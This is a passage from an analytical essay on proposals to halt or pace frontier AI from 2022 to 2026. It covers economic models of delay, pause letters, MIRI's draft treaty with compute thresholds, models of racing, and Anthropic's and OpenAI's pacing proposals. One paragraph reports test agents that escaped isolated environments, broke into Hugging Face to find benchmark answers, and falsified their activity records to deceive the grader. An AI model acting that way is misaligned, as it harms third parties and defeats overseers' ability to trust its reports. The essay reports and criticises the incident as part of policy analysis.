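The number of future people also depends on the risks that remain after AI. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that calculations of the value of safety work often ignore this background risk. If humanity faced a constant 0.1% risk each year, it could expect to last only about 1,000 more years, however well it handled AI. That is still much longer than 40 years, so future people would matter a great deal, but they would not outweigh everything else. Safety work has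 the enormous value that some arguments give it only if the yearly risk falls close to zero, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more hopeful cases.

Discounting has less predictable effects. In climate economics, a higher discount rate usually justifies doing less now, because most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes later. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the rate hardly mattered when clean and dirty energy were very close substitutes. When they were less close, the best policy at a rate of 0.1% was to switch to clean research immediately. At 1.5%, it was to switch about 50 years later and let temperatures rise almost to the level of disaster.

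In Bostrom's simpler models, a higher discount rate is a reason to delay AI, because the risk of death is immediate while the long lives AI might bring are mostly in the distant future. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of only 1% a year, he found that people who did not discount should launch immediately, while those with a 3% discount rate should wait 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that better life sooner. Knowing whether an economist prefers high or low discount rates is therefore not enough to tell whether they should support a pause.

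The productivity of safety research matters in nearly all of these models, and it is the assumption with the least evidence. In an earlier version of the growth paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the returns to research diminished quickly while the danger grew with the size of the economy. McAleese assumed steady progress, which would make a year of delay useful whenever it comes. Bostrom assumed a burst of progress after AGI arrives, in which case developers should save their delay until then, and a pause today would use up political support that they will need later.

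People could in principle settle this by observation, unlike the question of how much future generations matter, but no one has a reliable way to measure how quickly research is reducing the risk. Solar companies could see the price of a panel fall from year to year, whereas no one can directly measure the chance that a future superintelligence will go wrong.

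## The return of calls to halt advanced AI, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2024, some of the people who had trusted safety research most stopped believing it would be enough. They could not measure its progress any better than McAleese or Bostrom could. But AI was improving faster than many of them had expected, and nobody could explain how the new models worked inside. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public was also more willing to worry about extinction than these people had assumed.

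### Grace's case for slowing down

A month after that release, Katja Grace asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared a deadly superintelligence had hardly considered trying to stop anyone from building it. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys experts on the future of AI, thought they were applying a double standard. They had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet dismissed a campaign to slow AI down as hopelessly ambitious.

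Grace also disputed the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Besides nuclear power and human cloning, Grace cited vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

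These cases show that commercial or medical value does not guarantee that a technology will be developed quickly. They are weaker precedents for today's AI, because penicillin research in the 1930s had nothing like the hundreds of billions of dollars now being spent on AI.

Grace argued that even a year's delay could matter a lot, in reply to people who thought a campaign would gain only a year or two. Safety researchers would get another year's work done, relations between countries might improve, and opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading. Grace also argued that regulators would not have to understand AI very well, since badly informed rules often slow things down. That is true, but such rules could also slow safety research or mainly burden the more careful companies. Grace did not endorse any particular measure to slow AI, but wanted people to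 stop ruling out all such measures.

### The six-month pause

In its 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked only for research. In March 2023 the institute published another letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

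The signatories feared propaganda, the loss of satisfying jobs and, eventually, loss of control of civilization. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, they wanted governments to set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and fund safety research. The letter therefore combined restriction with research, and it did not ask for a halt to most AI development.

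The proposed six-month pause was unlikely to be long enough for its stated purpose, because nobody knew how to show that a system stronger than GPT-4 was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. No leading company paused. Amodei thought the idea premature, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had been losing confidence in its research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". The staff spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan.

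MIRI turned to politics in 2023. In the strategy statement it published in January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about an international agreement. GPT-4 was more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and the median estimate in a poll of MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. MIRI also thought the field had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed.

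The public, however, had surprised them. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, the US Senate majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

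MIRI now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that MIRI was putting public communication and policy first, although it would continue some research.

In 2008 Yudkowsky had preferred research because it needed fewer people to cooperate. In its later statement, MIRI called policy work "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other known plan was even less likely to do so. Because both chances are very small, this ranking could easily be reversed. One staff member disagreed with it in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research and that technical work on safety standards would also help regulators.

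The failure of MIRI's programme is also weak evidence about other people's programmes. MIRI had pursued unusual ideas and kept much of the work private. It was pessimistic about the rest of the field because it believed that most researchers were avoiding the central difficulties, which many of those researchers would dispute.

MIRI said it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They hoped that humans would first make themselves smarter, perhaps by uploading their minds, and then solve the problem, which means the halt could last a very long time.

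### From a pause to a prohibition

MIRI's researchers then began to work out what a halt would require. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommended that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and institutions they would need to stop AI development if they chose to. This is easier to agree on than a halt, because someone who thinks the danger is small can still want the option.

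Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim that if anybody anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Few experts are so certain, but anyone who believes the claim has no reason to race to build superintelligence, because they would die even if they won.

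On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that people with much less extreme views could sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, among the supporters. More than 50,000 people had signed when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on the statement, and more than 134,000 had by August 2026.

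The 2023 letter had proposed a minimum period, but this prohibition would end only when its conditions were met. The wording does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. The signatories also disagreed about whether it called for a ban. One of them wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. But Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, the prohibition is close to a licensing system.

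### How a halt would work

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It drafts a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. All four work at MIRI, but they base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, which they consider unacceptable, so a reader can accept it without sharing the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

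The draft limits training by the number of arithmetical operations it takes. Its thresholds are as follows.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approved techniques, and with the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Banned |

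The coalition could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody could recall the ones companies had already released for public download.

To enforce these thresholds, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft measures a cluster's power against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored range but would take very long to break the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

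Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The draft sets its limit at 16 chips, well below the size they are confident anyone could detect, so it relies on sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find the smaller data centres.

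It would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to interview and intelligence agencies to watch.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body, which could tighten or loosen the thresholds. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the thresholds at once, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed. Either government could therefore block a medium-sized training run in the other's territory, and neither has ever given a rival such power over civilian software.

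The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or cheated. If these failed, members could disrupt the offending project. The draft requires chips to be kept in declared places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. This is the least reassuring part of the plan, because disabling a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

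The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests for this, including several years of success in alignment research, general agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring. They think the halt could last decades but acknowledge that it might fail sooner. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to weigh the risk of leaving the agreement against the risk of staying in it.

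The paper also acknowledges that no government currently has the political will for this. It proposes reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations

The figure of 10²⁴ was already two years old. Miotti (2025) recommended it as a worldwide ceiling in *Taking control*, a set of proposals from the run-up to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have allowed revisions to the ceiling.

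The 2023 plan was looser in one important way because it exempted MAGIC, the proposed international institution. Miotti expected MAGIC to do the safety research that would make further progress possible. The 2025 draft has no such institution during the halt. This removes the danger that such an institution would lose control of an AI, but it also means researchers would have to learn about superintelligence without building anything close to it.

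In 2023, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for training a model would have affected only a few companies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, and some of them were free to download. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that amount. The ceiling would now ban training on a scale that many developers have already reached, so it is harder to win political support for it than when Miotti proposed it.

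Better methods have also reduced the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued from late 2023 to late 2026, a run of 10²⁴ operations would now achieve what took about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2023, roughly the scale outside experts estimate for GPT-4. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have kept new models below GPT-4 in 2023, but would now allow something like it. The ceiling would still be a severe restriction, because the best current models are far ahead of GPT-4.

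### Whether a rival would defect

Critics of a moratorium usually object that a country that stops while its rival continues will lose. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argued that a ban would give an enormous advantage to China, where Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion of investment on a path to superintelligence. Supporters of a moratorium partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* supports prohibiting superintelligence but opposes unilateral American restrictions on AI for the same reason.

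Grace had answered in 2022 that the race might not be worth winning. In an ordinary arms race, a country that builds weapons alone can take everything its rival has, so each side builds regardless of what the other does. If building would destroy everyone, neither side should build. Grace also considered an intermediate case, in which building costs 1 unit, each side has 10 units to lose, and there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything if either builds. If they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's 10 units. A side that builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so it should not build if its rival holds back. If its rival builds, it should build too, because it then loses 6 units on average instead of 10.

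With these numbers, mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of destruction is above 45%. The chance must be above 90% before a country should hold back while its rival builds. At 10%, a country should race whatever its rival does. But Grace chose the 10 units for illustration, and the calculation treats extinction as no worse than being conquered, which makes racing look better than it is.

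*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model without that assumption. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If the winner keeps control, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both get −C, where C can be larger than 1.

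A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. One that pauses has none, but becomes less likely to win. How much less depends on σ, which represents uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a little extra speed nearly guarantees victory. Suppose a state has a probability P of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. It will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1,

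and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Both pause whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, leaders will race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. They will pause, even without a promise from the other side, if they think it would be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, so a treaty with good inspection could lead both to pause. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the states are less sure that extra speed would bring victory.

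An uneven contest can be worse. If W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2, and one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. To pause, a government that is behind may therefore need to fear catastrophe more, or gain more from cooperating, than one that is ahead.

The model shows that self-interest does not always favour racing, but it also makes pausing look easier than it would be. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can still win and that its superintelligence would then be perfectly safe, which means that safety research succeeds during the pause. A halt that lasted years without producing a safe design would be much less attractive. Their model also leaves out verification, and governments would act on their beliefs about C, not its true value.

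Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and mention the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up. But a government gives up far less by testing models than by ceasing to build them. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Better methods and more chips

Even if everyone joined, researchers might make hardware limits useless by finding more efficient ways to train AI. At the past rate of improvement, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in a week. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

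That is why they also want to restrict research. Improvements can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. A similar improvement during a halt could make the thresholds outdated with little warning.

Restricting research answers the objection in principle, but it would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. A new method can fit on a few pages, and the failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s showed how easily such information spreads. The authors relied on there being few people who could do the work. They also warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. By Amodei's account, that automation has already begun, so the draft may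 need more intrusive controls than it contains.

Some critics worry about a hardware overhang, the sudden leap that chips accumulated during a halt could allow once it ends. The largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a six-month pause would allow roughly a doubling in their size. That is a modest problem, but the leap after a ten-year halt could be enormous.

Governments could reduce the danger of ending a halt by raising the limit on AI training in small steps, which the single monitored project in the 2025 draft would make possible. But this works only if the halt ends by agreement. If it collapsed, a country with large data centres could start a forbidden training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to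 rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of today's AI, so their plan gives up some safety for political support.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would also delay any help a safe superintelligence could give the sick and the old. Grace replied that narrower AI might deliver much of the medical progress without the danger, and the draft's exceptions for medicine follow the same idea, but nobody knows how much narrow AI could achieve. Grace also used the strep A vaccine to show that people can hold a technology back, but if the ban on trials delayed a successful vaccine by even one year, hundreds of thousands of people may have died as a result.

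People who make this objection tend to assume that, without a halt, superintelligence would work as intended. If there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, the expected death toll from going ahead is about 800 million, more than ten times the number of people who now die each year from all causes. As in the economic models, whether that justifies waiting decades depends on how much waiting reduces the risk and whether future generations count.

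A halt would need inspectors in data centres, registers of chips and surveillance of researchers, all of which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that continuing to develop advanced AI is far more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest keeping inspectors' powers narrow, making their work transparent and putting them under the control of several countries.

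This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon. But two of the same authors, Barnett and Scher, had been less confident six months earlier. They rated the danger of a permanent bad regime as medium both under a halt and if governments continued to regulate AI lightly. They rated it as high only for a project in which the American government tried to dominate AI. They preferred a halt because it had lower risks of lost control, misuse and war. The draft treaty's council would also give two governments a veto over AI research everywhere, and one of them already runs an authoritarian state.

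### Polls, Congress and the courts

Majorities in opinion polls have consistently favoured caution. In 2023 about 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause, according to polls cited by Roussel and colleagues. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of it. Common Dreams has since reported that 68% of US voters back the Sanders and Casar bill.

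Campaigners have read too much into these figures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that number includes everyone who did not choose the status quo. Campaign groups also paid for several of the polls. It is easy to agree that a technology should be safe first, and the headline results do not show how many people would still agree if a halt meant higher prices, slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

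The Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reached Congress in September 2026 and has not become law. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, *Reason* magazine (November 2026) reported that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor rule is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, but the earlier it applies, the more ordinary AI it is likely to cover. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Either law would bind developers in the United States, so by Scher and colleagues' estimate it might gain only about six months unless other countries followed.

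Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. In early December the case was three weeks old. Unlike an award of damages, an order to stop development could come before a disaster, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to apply a consumer protection law to one that has not happened.

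## Slowing AI so that safety research can catch up, 2023 to 2026

The companies in that lawsuit never accepted the six-month pause demanded in the 2023 letter. But starting that year, several promised to stop under certain conditions, chiefly if a model became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. Such a promise links restriction to research, because a company with better safeguards has less reason to hold back.

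### Promises to stop

Anthropic published the first such promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Testers check whether a model could, for example, copy itself onto other computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. The results place the model at one of several levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and each higher level requires stronger safeguards. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must hold the model back, and under the original policy it also had to pause the training of stronger models. OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

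OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the annual growth of AI capability, with an international inspectorate to back the agreement. It did not specify a rate.

A company that expects its safeguards to be ready in time can make a conditional promise without expecting to give anything up. The promise is tested only when keeping it would require a sacrifice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early case. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards, with only a general description of the fourth. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

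That promise was minor. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its central one, the pledge to halt development, citing less cautious rivals. But it already had rivals when it wrote the policy in 2023, so the policy had always been weakest under the competition it was written for.

By the middle of 2026 Anthropic was saying that no company could slow AI development alone. Its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, Semafor reported, and Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if one developer stopped, the others would race ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in the same month Amodei asked for laws under which governments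 could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He compared such laws with the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. He had objected to the 2023 pause because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Slowing down to study their alignment, Amodei wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could do all these things, which made them more dangerous and more worth studying. He thought that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

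This is a good argument about experiments on models, but the 2023 letter's signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and a way to track computing power. None of this had to wait for better models, and Amodei was still asking for much of it three years later.

Two things had changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons.

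The other was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can exploit flaws in software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that the agents communicated through a software repository shared by their isolated test environments. They broke into Hugging Face because they believed some of the answers were there, then altered the records of their own activity to deceive the automatic grader. The incident is still alarming as a sign of what can happen inside a laboratory, but less so as a sign of what OpenAI's released products would do, because the company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

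Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei never explained how he got from this incident to a swarm that could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. This is a fair criticism of his timeline, but his broader point does not depend on the timeline, since more capable agents with the same faults could plainly do more damage.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

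- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
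- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step needed help from governments, partly because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law.

### Who would set the pace

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. The essay won much more agreement among companies than the 2023 letter had. Critics on the left and right noticed that the firms that agreed were already ahead.

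Il Foglio called the plan a kind of cartel. A company that voluntarily accepts a costly rule gains an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else, because rivals may find it harder to bear. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. Amodei had answered similar charges in August, saying that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training (Fortune, 2026).

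Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, says that model legislation from Anthropic set its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, about 1% of what the largest systems now use. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. If the account is right, the draft would have covered many developers far behind the leaders. That would be a serious fault, but legislators could correct it by changing one number.

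The evaluators' independence is harder to secure. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, and that METR receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. A contract as large as Accenture's gives a firm a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Anthropic proposed a partial remedy earlier in the year, as The Decoder described. Companies would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing a lenient one.

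Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited by the company can at most publish a complaint or leave. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

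President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Sixteen days later he unveiled a voluntary safety accord signed by six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company was to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of governments later turning the measures into law. The accord adopted much of Amodei's first step but didn't limit the speed of development.

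Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety but also to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and Beijing objected to the pairing. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. The two policies can be compatible if the United States is willing to trade the chip controls away, but Amodei presented them as something to keep. The United States and China still agreed later that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

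### Five principles for a law

By 30 November, when he published the sequel, Amodei was treating legislation as essential. Self-regulation could not be a complete solution, because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger everybody. He proposed five elements for a law that would apply only to the leading developers:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would disclose serious incidents publicly.
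- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory for every leading company.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
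- **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of capability and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The emphasis on internal use improves on rules that apply only at release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) had recommended slowing the release of models without slowing their development, much as drug companies may study a dangerous compound but not sell it. That would protect customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

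Amodei also wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points but doubted that the first three principles would effectively constrain companies. He thought a company determined to game a risk report could probably do so. Even the well-meaning companies that let evaluators in did not show them everything an employee sees, in order to protect trade secrets.

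Anthropic took some steps on its own, which Amodei described as experiments. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with a total of more than 100 to follow, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will use that model for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of later ones. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was very substantial in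 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Where to put the thresholds

Amodei did not say how capable a model would have to be before the fifth principle applied. On the same day, OpenAI suggested a way to measure that capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared thresholds of this kind eight days earlier.

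The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a passage has N words or pieces of words, and that the model gave each one, before seeing it, a probability pᵢ. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the results are hard to dispute if every company uses the same text and divides it up in the same way.

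Perplexity also misses much of what AI systems can do. Companies now train models further after they have learned to predict text, by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this can make a model much better at breaking into computers without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also stays the same whether one agent is working or seven hundred are working together. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, and these would have to measure much of what it misses.

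OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing, since models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. This is a sensible place to start because every later check depends on reliable monitoring. But OpenAI's statement gives no particular role to government, so a company could ignore a result it disliked.

### How much time the measures would buy

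The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated the effect of Amodei's measures. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones. The first is when AI can do the work of the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
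|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Postponing the training run has a much smaller effect. In the group's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than the six-week postponement because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run will use whatever the company has learned by the time it starts in January.

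A simple calculation shows why a waiting period has more effect, and why its effect is still limited. During the wait, researchers go on using the old model. If the old one speeds up their work by a factor of a and the new one by a factor of b, a wait of w days costs them

w(1 − a/b)

days of progress. With invented values of 1.5 for a, 2 for b and 75 days for w, the loss is about 19 days. Four such generations of models would lose about 75 days. The loss grows when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, so the rule has most effect during the rapid progress it is meant to slow.

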